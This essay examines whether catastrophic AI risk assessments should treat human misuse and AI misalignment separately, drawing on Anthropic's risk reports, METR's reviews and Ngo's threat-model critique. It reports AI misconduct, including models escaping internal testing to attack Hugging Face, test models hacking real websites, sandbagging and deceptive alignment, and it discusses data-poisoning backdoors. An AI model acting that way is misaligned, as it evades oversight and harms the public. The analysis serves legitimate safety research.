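# Should catastrophic risk assessments distinguish AI misuse from AI misalignment?

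## What a catastrophic risk assessment measures, and where the source of harm enters

A catastrophic risk assessment of an AI system estimates how likely the system is to contribute to harm on a very large scale, such as a pandemic, the collapse of critical infrastructure or the permanent loss of human control over AI. AI companies assess their most powerful models this way, and some laws now require them to. The result helps a developer decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

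An AI system can contribute to a catastrophe in two ways. A person may use it to do harm, or the system may itself act against the intentions of the people who built and run it. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether an assessment should separate the two. Some favour a source-neutral assessment, which considers only what the system could do and so gives the same answer whether the harm would start with a person or with the AI. Others favour a source-specific assessment, which estimates the risks of human misuse and of the AI's own misaligned action separately.

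The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by over 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Severity is less disputed here than probability. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how the AI company Google DeepMind plans to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work. They consider only harms "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and deliberately leave the exact threshold open, though a fatal self-driving car crash falls below it and the permanent destruction of humanity above it. With most technologies, they argue, developers can release in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. Nobody can do that with a harm of this size, so an assessor has to reason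 from evidence about the system and its surroundings, without a record of past catastrophes.

The source of a harm greatly affects its probability but has little effect on its severity. An engineered pathogen kills as many people whether a person or an AI system started the work. However, an AI system that resists correction could make a harm harder to stop once it has begun.

### The terms

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a hacker has a model plan an attack on a power grid. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of ends, or use of means, that its developers and users did not intend, as when a coding agent hides a vulnerability in its own work so that it can later deploy code without review. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to civilisational disaster, similarly describes misalignment as a divergence from the intended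 objectives or constraints, and notes that a misused system may accurately follow a harmful human purpose.

Capability is what a system can do when testers draw out its best performance, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a web server. Propensity is how likely a system is to do something of its own accord in given circumstances. For example, an agent might try to get round a file lock in three runs out of a hundred. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, covers both. For capability, it lists scores on a virology test, where human experts got 22% and two comparison models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder, got about 27% and 26%, with margins of error of seven or eight points. For propensity, it measures how often a model's answers contradict things the model has demonstrably learned. Neither figure can be worked out from the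 other. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives a model's tendency to hallucinate as an example of a propensity, so the term is not limited to sinister behaviour.

An affordance is a tool, permission or form of access that a deployed system has, such as a connection to a company's code repository with the right to merge changes without review. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates affordances from permissions, which authorise a system to use what an affordance offers. In its terms, the connection would be an affordance and the right to merge would be a permission. It calls both extrinsic factors because they depend on how people deploy the system, in contrast to the intrinsic factors of capability and propensity. In what follows, "affordance" includes permissions.

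A threat model describes a path from an AI system to a harm, including who or what acts and how. For example, a novice with no laboratory training uses a chatbot to troubleshoot failed attempts to grow a pathogen, eventually succeeds, and releases it. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI, uses the term "risk modelling" instead because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

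In traditional security work, the actor in a threat model is an outside attacker. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of AI agents, puts the agent itself in that role. It gives an agent simulated tools for high-risk actions in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, then puts the agent under pressure and records whether it uses them. Because the tools supply the dangerous capability, the test measures the agent's propensity to use it. The paper assumes that the agent's motive is to put finishing the task above the safety rules, rather than malice. It calls the result "misuse", but under the definitions above it is misalignment, because no person intends the harm. Assessors of human misuse worry about largely the same domains, so the name of a domain, such as cyber or biological, does not show which source of harm an assessor has in mind.

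### Who the adversary is

Shah and colleagues sort risks into four areas, and the sorting turns on who, if anyone, is the adversary.

- In misuse the user is the adversary. Their example is an AI system that helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure.
- In misalignment the AI is the adversary. It might give confident answers that survive human scrutiny while it knows them to be wrong.
- In a mistake there is no adversary. An agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage.
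- Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm.

This report concerns misuse and misalignment. Like this report, Shah and colleagues set aside mistakes and structural risks. They exclude mistakes because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe accidents rare, and structural risks because they tend to need tailored remedies, often new norms or institutions that no single developer can provide.

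They grouped risks by adversary because they wanted each group to contain risks that similar countermeasures can address, and countermeasures against bad human actors differ considerably from those against bad AI actors. They state that the groups overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

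Their definitions differ from the ones in this reference in two ways. First, they define both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intent. Their "misuse" therefore excludes a developer who uses its own model to harm the public, which the definition above includes. Second, they require that a misaligned system act "knowingly", which they read very broadly. In their sense, a system knows the reason for its behaviour if that reason lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. If an AI makes a joke about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral, the reason for the harm lies outside the system, so the harm counts as a mistake. This is a sensible way to tell misalignment from accident, and the rest of this report does not need a stricter test.

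Shah and colleagues also make the stronger claim that misalignment is a property of the AI system itself, while misuse depends on the setting. They trace misalignment to specification gaming, where training rewards something other than what the designers wanted, and goal misgeneralisation, where the system learns a goal that fits its training but goes wrong in new situations. Both are in the model before deployment. They say examining the model is therefore enough to assess misalignment for specific inputs, whereas assessing misuse requires looking at the wider deployment.

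This seems right about whether a system is misaligned, but wrong if extended to how much risk follows. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in AI systems, treats loss of control as requiring both strong capabilities and the propensity to use them to take control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a third condition, a deployment environment in which the system has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm. Shah and colleagues themselves note that a system may show harmless goals in some contexts and undesirable ones in others. The restriction to "specific inputs" therefore matters a great deal, because the deployment determines which inputs the system receives.

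### Four stages at which an assessment can be neutral or specific

Whether an assessment should distinguish misuse from misalignment is at least four separate questions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the established standards and divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For this dispute, it is more useful to divide it into the four points where an assessor has to choose between neutrality and specificity.

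| Stage | A source-neutral choice | A source-specific choice |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | One level of hacking ability triggers further safeguards, whoever directs the hacking | One level for help to human attackers, another for attacks that the system could start itself |
| Running tests | Testers measure what the system can do at full effort | Testers also measure how much better people do with the system, and how often it misbehaves unprompted |
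| Choosing safeguards | The same protections against any dangerous action | Vetting for users, limits on permissions for the system |
| Estimating total risk | One figure for each kind of harm | A figure for each source, then a sum |

An assessor can consistently treat misuse and misalignment alike at one stage and separately at another. One assessor might use a single hacking test for both, because the hacking is the difficult part, but still insist on separate risk estimates, because the number of criminals in the world is unrelated to a model's dispositions. Another might want separate thresholds but accept some shared safeguards. The definition of model weight exfiltration in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* suits this second view. It covers transfers by the model itself as well as by unauthorised outsiders, so a developer who secures the weights considers both.

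An assessor who has only a total risk estimate cannot work out how much of the risk comes from misuse and how much from misalignment, and so cannot tell whether the next safeguard should target users or the system. Separate estimates preserve this information and can still be added to give the total.

### A formula for total risk

The following formula is this reference's own. It is a piece of bookkeeping and not a forecast.

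expected catastrophes = sum over sources of (opportunities × chance that an opportunity becomes an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds)

For misuse, an opportunity is a user with access to the system, and the chance of an attempt depends on what that user intends and what deters them. For misalignment, an opportunity is a deployment that gives the system enough access to do great harm, and the chance of an attempt depends on the system's propensities. In both cases, capability affects the last factor. If a system could not cause the harm even when directed to, both terms are zero regardless of the other factors, which is the inability argument.

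The three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* fit the misalignment term fairly well. The deployment environment governs the opportunities, propensity governs the attempts, and capability governs the successes, although the access that the environment provides also helps attempts succeed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also distinguishes the sources of harm within one model, with variables for capability, autonomy, external access, the degree of misalignment and the severity of human misuse. The paper assigns no probabilities to existential outcomes.

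In an example with invented numbers, ten million people use a system in one year, one in a million of them attempts a catastrophe with it, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. In the same year, 10,000 deployments give the system a high level of access. Each has a one in 100,000 chance of leading to an attempt by the system, and each attempt has a one in ten chance of succeeding.

- Misuse: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.01
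- Misalignment: 10,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/10 = 0.01

The total is 0.02 expected catastrophes a year, or one every fifty years if nothing changes. Suppose the developer vets its users and removes nine in ten of the malicious ones. The misuse term drops from 0.01 to 0.001, the misalignment term stays at 0.01, and the total falls by 45%, to 0.011. Even perfect vetting could not bring the total below 0.01. A capability test would give the same score before and after the vetting.

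A gain in capability has a different effect. If a new version of the system doubled the chance of success for both sources, the original total would double to 0.04. But there is no reason to expect the two chances to change by the same factor, and in the example they start a hundredfold apart. Success also depends on more than capability. A human attacker may need materials, money and time without police interference, while the misaligned system in the example already has a high level of access. It would be easy to construct a case in which the human attacker had the advantage instead.

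Although the two terms are equal, they also differ in how soon an assessor could check the figures behind them against experience. The misuse figures imply ten attempts a year, nearly all of them failures from which police and developers could learn, so an assessor could check them quite soon. The misalignment figures imply one attempt every ten years, so checking them would take a very long time.

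Averages can mislead here too, because the example assumes that the malicious users whom vetting removes are as dangerous as those it misses. Suppose instead that nine of the ten yearly attackers had no chance of success and the tenth had one chance in 100. The average would still be one in 1,000, but vetting that stopped the nine and missed the tenth would leave the misuse term unchanged at 0.01.

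Some paths to catastrophe involve both misuse and misalignment, and adding the two risks together would count those paths twice unless there is a rule for assigning them. The simplest rule is to classify each path by where it starts. A system that recruits a malicious helper would then fall under misalignment, while a person who deliberately trains a system to act destructively by itself would fall under misuse.

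Two risks with the same expected number of catastrophes can differ in the chance that any catastrophe happens. Human attackers mostly decide independently, but ten thousand deployments of one model share the same weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents built on the same model may fail in correlated ways, though evidence from deployed systems is limited. In the extreme case, there is one chance in 100,000 that the model has a flaw that makes it attempt a catastrophe in all 10,000 deployments, and without the flaw it never attempts one. The expected number is still 0.01, because the flaw would lead to 1,000 successes. But the chance of any misalignment catastrophe is about one in 100,000, compared with about one in 100 when deployments are independent. Real systems presumably fall between these two cases, and readers can't tell where if an assessment reports only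 the expected number.

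## The case for assessing capability alone

The best reason to make an assessment source-neutral is the inability argument. If no attempt would succeed, the assessor does not need to know who would make one. This would be true even if all ten million users in the earlier example wanted to commit mass murder and all ten thousand deployments contained a hostile system.

### How close to zero the chance must be

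The chance that an opportunity becomes an attempt cannot be more than one. Setting it to one for both sources gives a ceiling on the risk, with no intentions or propensities in it:

expected catastrophes ≤ sum over sources of (opportunities × chance that an attempt succeeds)

This ceiling is hard to use in practice. The total in that example, which used invented numbers, was 0.02 expected catastrophes a year. The ceiling would fall to 0.02 only if attempts succeeded no more than about once in 500 million tries. Nobody could establish a rate that low by counting failures, because a tester who sees no successes in n independent trials can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3/n. The tester would therefore need about 1.5 billion trials without a success.

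The inability argument therefore needs an explanation of why attempts fail. Usually it is that the system cannot do something that every route to the harm requires. If a model cannot plan a week of laboratory work, it cannot do so for the ten-millionth user any more than for the first. What remains is the chance that the assessor is wrong and the system has the capability after all. Call this chance q. Then, roughly,

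expected catastrophes = q × expected catastrophes if the system has the capability

An assessor can reasonably ignore who might make an attempt only while very confident that the system lacks the capability. For example, assume that if the system has the capability, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.02 a year. If q, the probability that it has the capability, is 1%, the overall expected number is 0.0002 a year, or one every 5,000 years. If the assessor has also underestimated the number of attempts tenfold, the figure rises to 0.002, or one every 500 years. If q is 50%, the same mistake gives 0.1, or one every ten years.

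One capability test result can cover both misuse and misalignment because a hostile user and a misaligned system draw on the same AI abilities. But the test has to bring out everything the system can do, which it will not if the system deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). It also has to account for the skills of the people using the system. A system that could not build a weapon alone might still supply the one step that a skilled team lacks, so a claim that a system lacks a dangerous capability has to cover what it adds to such a team as well as what it can do unaided.

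### From two questions to a threshold

The practice of assessing capability first goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), although the paper did not recommend assessing capability alone. It proposed dangerous capability evaluations to test what a model could do and alignment evaluations to test what it would do. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that it was misused or misaligned. The initial judgement therefore doesn't depend on which of the two would cause the harm. Intentions and propensities were considered afterwards, since a developer who wanted to deploy such a model would need strong controls against misuse and strong assurance that the model would behave as intended.

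Companies began to turn the idea into policy the same year. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks over the following nine months. These policies rested on if-then commitments, in which a company agrees in advance that if X happens it will do Y, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes them in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's first version called for the same level of protection, the third of its safety levels, whether a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous capabilities.

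### Why testers use reduced-refusal models

An ordinary chatbot will usually refuse to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen because its developer trained it to refuse, so a tester can't tell from the refusal whether the model could have answered correctly. Developers therefore run dangerous-capability tests on a reduced-refusal model, a version they have trained to refuse rarely.

Such a model approximates what an attacker would have after getting past the refusals. An attacker who stole the weights could retrain them, and one without the weights could look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the ordinary model to comply. The retraining need not be extensive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 describes Claude Gov, a model given light extra training to refuse less in classified government work. It complied with apparent misuse significantly more often, in some cases outside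 the areas where Anthropic had meant to reduce refusals.

The same kind of test also works for misalignment, because a system pursuing its own goals would have no reason to refuse its own plans. Model theft can also lead to either kind of harm. Anthropic warns that attackers who stole a model could deliberately misuse it or give it malign goals.

Removing refusals is only part of elicitation. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the tester keeps the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. Anthropic thought the tests had probably not missed much. But such omissions always make a model look less capable than it is, so an assessor who relies on the argument has to try at least as hard as a capable attacker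 would.

### What makes capability easier to assess

Even an assessor who wants to know about intentions may be unable to find out. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist can ask the same question in the same words. An AI system's dispositions are also hard to establish, partly because it may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it had designed its methods for finding dangerous goals with the models of that time in mind, and that more capable models might be better able to subvert those methods.

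Overt behaviour can also go unnoticed. Mowshowitz points to a test in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Assessing capability also gives earlier warning. A model must have an ability before anyone can use it for that purpose, and to observe how often a model would misuse an ability it lacks, testers have to simulate the ability, as *PropensityBench* does. However, it is hard to predict how much earlier the warning will come. Anthropic's original policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. By October 2024, Anthropic had concluded that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, and it was relying on observation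 and rough forecasts.

The remaining practical argument is that capability thresholds are easier to enforce. An outside reviewer can rerun a capability test and compare the score with a threshold fixed in advance, but can't check a claim about what ten million users want in the same way. A single threshold also gives a developer less room to explain away a bad result by pointing to whichever of misuse or misalignment looks less worrying at the time.

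### Anthropic's automated-research threat model

Most of Anthropic's February 2026 report treats misuse and misalignment separately. One of its four threat models covers AI systems that sabotage the organisation using them, and two cover people who want chemical or biological weapons. The fourth, automated research and development, covers misuse and misalignment together.

Anthropic expected that AI might do most or all of the work of advancing fields such as robotics, energy, cyberwarfare and AI itself within a few years. If people controlled the AI systems, this could upset the balance of power. An authoritarian regime, for example, might turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage in warfare and in surveillance of its citizens. If the AI systems had dangerous goals, they might use the new technology themselves, and in the worst case humanity would lose control of civilisation. Anthropic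 also feared that automating AI research would speed up AI progress so much that it brought on a very broad set of other risks. It thought the stakes could be several times those of any other threat model, but had no agreed estimate of the likelihood.

The assessment still takes only five pages. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe by any of these routes "very low". Its one reason was that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not at or very close to the point of fully automating research. Anthropic considered this sufficient and did not separately discuss how people used the model or how the model behaved. An ambitious government and a rogue system would both need that ability.

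Anthropic needed a longer argument to show that the risk of sabotage was low, because it accepted that some of its models already wrote large amounts of critical code and had extensive access to sensitive assets. It therefore had to include evidence about the models' goals and about monitoring, and it rated the risk slightly higher, as "very low but not negligible".

The evidence for inability compared Opus 4.6 with an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. This is a low bar on purpose. A model that cannot replace a junior researcher certainly cannot replace the whole research staff. By February, though, the model was close to the bar:

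- On one internal suite of AI research tasks, Opus 4.6 reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks.
- On another suite it scored 0.613. Anthropic had set a rule-out line of 0.6, below which it would have considered the model clearly short of an entry-level researcher.
- On the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, it solved an average of 21.24 problems out of 45.
- Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving. It thought progress had been fairly steady over the past year, but had low confidence in this.
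- In a survey of 16 technical staff, none, by Anthropic's account, thought it more likely than not that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools.

Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, above the line of 0.6, so this test could no longer support the claim of inability. With most of the other tests near their ceilings, that claim rested mainly on the survey. The score does not show that Opus 4.6 was as good as a junior researcher, and the line was only the judgement of the person who designed the suite.

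METR is an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that five of the survey's 16 respondents had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify and then counted all 16 as saying no, although one of them had never directly answered the question. The wording may also have pushed people towards "no", because the key question came under a label about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

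METR's more serious complaint was that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. People who put the chance at 40% and at one in a million would have ticked the same box. Based on the survey, q could therefore be anywhere between zero and a half for a junior researcher's job. It must be lower for full automation, but we can't tell from the survey how much lower.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its published evidence was too weak to establish it.

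METR also questioned whether Anthropic was trying to rule out the right capability. Even if AI could not fully automate AI research, it could still speed up progress enormously by doing all the engineering, running all the experiments and analysing the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had given no argument for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, though METR thought the assumption was likely correct.

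### When the tests stop ruling the capability out

The main objection to assessing capability alone is that once an AI system has a dangerous capability, or may well have it, the upper limit on risk is too high to be of much use. The assessor then has to ask who would try to cause a catastrophe, and how often.

Anthropic came close to this point early in 2026. On 10 February it announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross its research threshold, but that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August the company was less confident. Its next risk report covered an unreleased system, Model 2, and Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), quotes its explanation that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

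Two of the remaining measures gave quite different impressions of Model 2. On an internal index that combines many benchmarks, according to Mowshowitz, it was only 1.5 points ahead of other models within the company, or about a month of progress. On a measure of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released. An assessor who saw only one of these results could reach a different conclusion about the size of the advance depending on which one it was.

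Outside testers had the same trouble. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made mistakes in a more open-ended task, such as choosing poor measures of success to pursue. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported, based on METR's tests of public models, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

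Testers can respond by writing harder tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one from the research organisation Epoch AI, in which AI agents try to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they have never seen. The human researchers' technique had a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved 15% of its gains, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test is far from saturated, and the result supports the view that the leading models of October 2026 could not do a whole research project alone.

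They may still have posed considerable risk by speeding up research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports the main findings of an investigation, published by METR in November, into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Between October 2025 and October 2026, capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months, and AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace continued. Systems that probably could not yet invent a good method unaided had helped to double the speed of progress. METR had pointed out this gap in its review of the February report.

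### Thresholds as triggers

Defenders of capability-first assessment reasonably reply that a threshold is meant to help developers decide when to look more closely, not to estimate risk. Similarly, a smoke alarm is useful even if it can't distinguish a house fire from burnt toast, as long as someone checks when it goes off.

Anthropic's documents mostly support this reading. Under the policy in force in early February 2026, the research threshold applied whether the risk came from misuse or misalignment, but crossing it required the company to write a case identifying the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had dealt with them. The February *Risk Report* adds that if Anthropic became less confident that Opus 4.6 lacked the relevant capabilities, its reports would have to be more comprehensive. For sabotage, Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are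 that a developer's safety case may start out simple and rely heavily on capability limits while the risk is merely plausible, but will need other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

A model can also cross a threshold while posing a low risk, if the threshold serves as a warning. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

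The reply justifies using capability alone to set thresholds, but not to estimate total risk, which still has to be estimated some other way once a model crosses a threshold. It also depends on tests detecting that crossing in time, which is in doubt once the tests saturate. A developer can get round this by assuming that a model has crossed the threshold whenever it cannot rule that out. Anthropic did something like this when it promised a sabotage report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This approach produces some unnecessary reports, but that seems a minor drawback.

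The argument that capability thresholds are easy to enforce has held up less well. A threshold is easy to enforce only if everybody agrees what it means, and in April 2026 Anthropic had to clarify its own, which referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

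These differ greatly. Cotra estimates that if the extra speed comes from better algorithms and not from more computing power, doubling the pace of capabilities progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and computing power stays the same, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the speed-up needed by late 2026 at around ten times, while stressing how uncertain this is. In Anthropic's February survey of its staff, the median estimate of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 was 100%, which would already put the model at the threshold on the reading that Anthropic rejected.

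*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected of future models rather than on a test result. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, but outsiders cannot check a forecast by rerunning a test. They also could not check much of METR's investigation, because the published version omits most of the evidence that its investigators found most informative. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

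Even assessments that look at misalignment separately still use evidence that models lack certain capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 begins its argument on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to plan without leaving traces in their written reasoning. As Mowshowitz notes, the report concedes that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too.

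## The case that misuse and misalignment are not two kinds of risk

Under the inability argument, the source of a harm is irrelevant only while a system is too weak to cause it. Another argument for neutrality, that misuse and misalignment are a poor way to divide up the risks, would apply to strong systems too. Ngo (2024) made this case in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk that drew on research he had done at OpenAI. The other speakers at the event disagreed about how many types of AI risk there were, but all counted at least these two. Partly as a provocation, Ngo asked what would happen if everyone dropped the distinction.

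### Paths that converge after the first step

Ngo starts with the shift from chatbots to agents. A malicious person using a chatbot has to do most of the harm themselves, but they can give an agent an instruction and leave it to make its own plans and deal with obstacles. The result looks identical in many ways to a misaligned agent pursuing the same aim, "except for the very first bit", and Ngo doubts that this difference is the best basis for sorting threats.

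An incident in July 2026 illustrates the point. Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was autonomous, but the public learned where it had come from through OpenAI's disclosure.

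The agents' origin mattered a good deal once people knew it. If a criminal gang had sent them, the obvious response would have been to find the gang and cut off its access. But the models had escaped from a developer's internal testing, and *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a debate about regulation and how to test frontier models.

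The first step also matters when estimating risk. In the formula given earlier, the number of opportunities and the chance that an opportunity becomes an attempt both concern what happens up to that step, and only the chance of success concerns what happens after it. If people increasingly misuse AI by handing the whole job to an agent, the chances of success for misuse and misalignment, which were a hundredfold apart in the invented example, should move closer together. But Ngo's argument gives no reason to expect humans and AI systems to make attempts equally often.

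### Technical problems that come in pairs

Someone might accept all this and still want the distinction for technical work, so that researchers don't neglect misalignment. Ngo replies that people who tried really hard to prevent misuse would end up doing a lot of the same work anyway. He gives several pairs of problems:

| Misalignment problem | Misuse problem | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
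| Monitoring how AI systems behave | Monitoring how users interact with them | Much of the monitoring infrastructure |
| Detecting deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well until it switches to a quite different policy | Detecting a backdoor, where someone has trained a model to misbehave when it meets a trigger | Certain inputs radically change the model's behaviour |
| Stopping AI systems from passing each other hidden messages | Stopping people from jailbreaking a model | One party's input leads an AI to do something bad |

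The closest analogy is probably between backdoors and deceptive alignment. A tester who has only the finished model has the same difficulty detecting both, because the tests may never include the input that would reveal the problem.

However, a tester can investigate how a backdoor got into a model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI models, cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Somebody had to write those documents and get them into the training data, so an auditor can look for both the documents and the culprit. If a model became deceptive through ordinary training, there would be no such documents or culprit to find. Even when poisoned data exists, it can be very hard to detect. In another experiment the report cites, an AI judge failed to filter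 out the poisoned examples even with exact information about how the attack worked and what the backdoored behaviour looked like.

So the pairing works quite well for inspecting a finished model and less well for preventing the problem. Shah and colleagues kept the two risks apart because they expected the countermeasures to differ. How much the safeguards overlap in practice is an empirical question that a list of analogies can't settle.

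### Misaligned coalitions

Ngo argues that, for governance, who the actor is matters more than which category the risk belongs to. He points out that most of the worst bioweapons have probably come from state militaries, although people often discuss bioweapons as a misuse problem in which terrorists build a weapon using a company's open model. A state would have powerful AI even if nobody released an open model, and open models might help the people working on defence. Someone worried about states might therefore want more open release, while someone worried about terrorists might want less.

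Misalignment varies in the same way. A misaligned AI might be running on a server in the Bahamas, serving a million users from a company's servers, or in use throughout a major military. He regards these as very different threat models.

He proposes to replace both labels with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. The humans or the AIs might be in charge, or nobody might know which, but he thinks this usually makes no difference to the work of stopping the coalition. He cares more about whether the coalition is small or large. People who fear small coalitions worry that AI will become too decentralised, while people who fear large ones worry that it will become too centralised. He does not want AI safety to split into two political camps over this.

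The idea is useful for cases where people and AI systems work together, but it leaves out cases such as a lone attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible and may have no interest in power. It also leaves out who is in charge, which can matter. If the humans lead, deleting the AI leaves them free to try again with another one, and if the AI leads, arresting the humans may leave it running.

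The bioweapons example supports modelling actors in more detail. An open model would get the same score on a capability test whether the main danger came from terrorists or from states, but the right decision about releasing it could differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without an open release terrorists would cause 0.001 expected catastrophes a year and states 0.01, a total of 0.011. If the release made the terrorist risk five times as large and better defences halved the state risk, the total would fall slightly, to 0.010. If the terrorist risk became ten times as large instead, the total would rise to 0.015. An assessor can't tell which case applies without estimates for each actor. Rejecting the labels "misuse" and "misalignment" therefore does not by itself support assessing capability alone, and this example supports assessing actors as well.

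### Harm that nobody set out to cause

An older version of this debate contrasts misuse with accidents, meaning harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Accidents include misalignment as well as simple mistakes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found both categories useful but thought they drew attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed.

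Their example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but so would weaker incentives to turn the brake off.

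Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this way of looking at risk the structural perspective. They compare it to asking why a slope became so steep instead of what set off the avalanche. The perspective also covers harms that occur without anyone misusing an AI system or any system malfunctioning. For example, if AI made it easier to track a rival's nuclear missiles and submarines, a government that only wanted to defend itself might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis.

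Krueger (2023) went further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thinks that the large majority of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, such as the risk of human extinction, is structural, like climate change. In his view, calling a disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable and so excuses developers who should have known better. Calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted to destroy the world, and almost nobody does. He thinks it more likely that fairly selfish people will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

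Part of the disagreement that followed was about words. Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, replied that when a company releases a product, "accident" sounds to him like an accusation. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" suggests instead that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but still worried that people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

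Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, raised a more substantial objection. If an AI kills everyone, the people who turned it on either wanted that to happen or did not. He finds it very useful to say which he means, because newcomers keep assuming he means the first. Rob Bensinger agreed that the underlying concepts are natural, even if the terms are not ideal. He would classify cases by their results. If someone tries to become a dictator but fails to align the AI, Bensinger counts the outcome as an accident, because what they wanted makes no difference if they could not achieve it.

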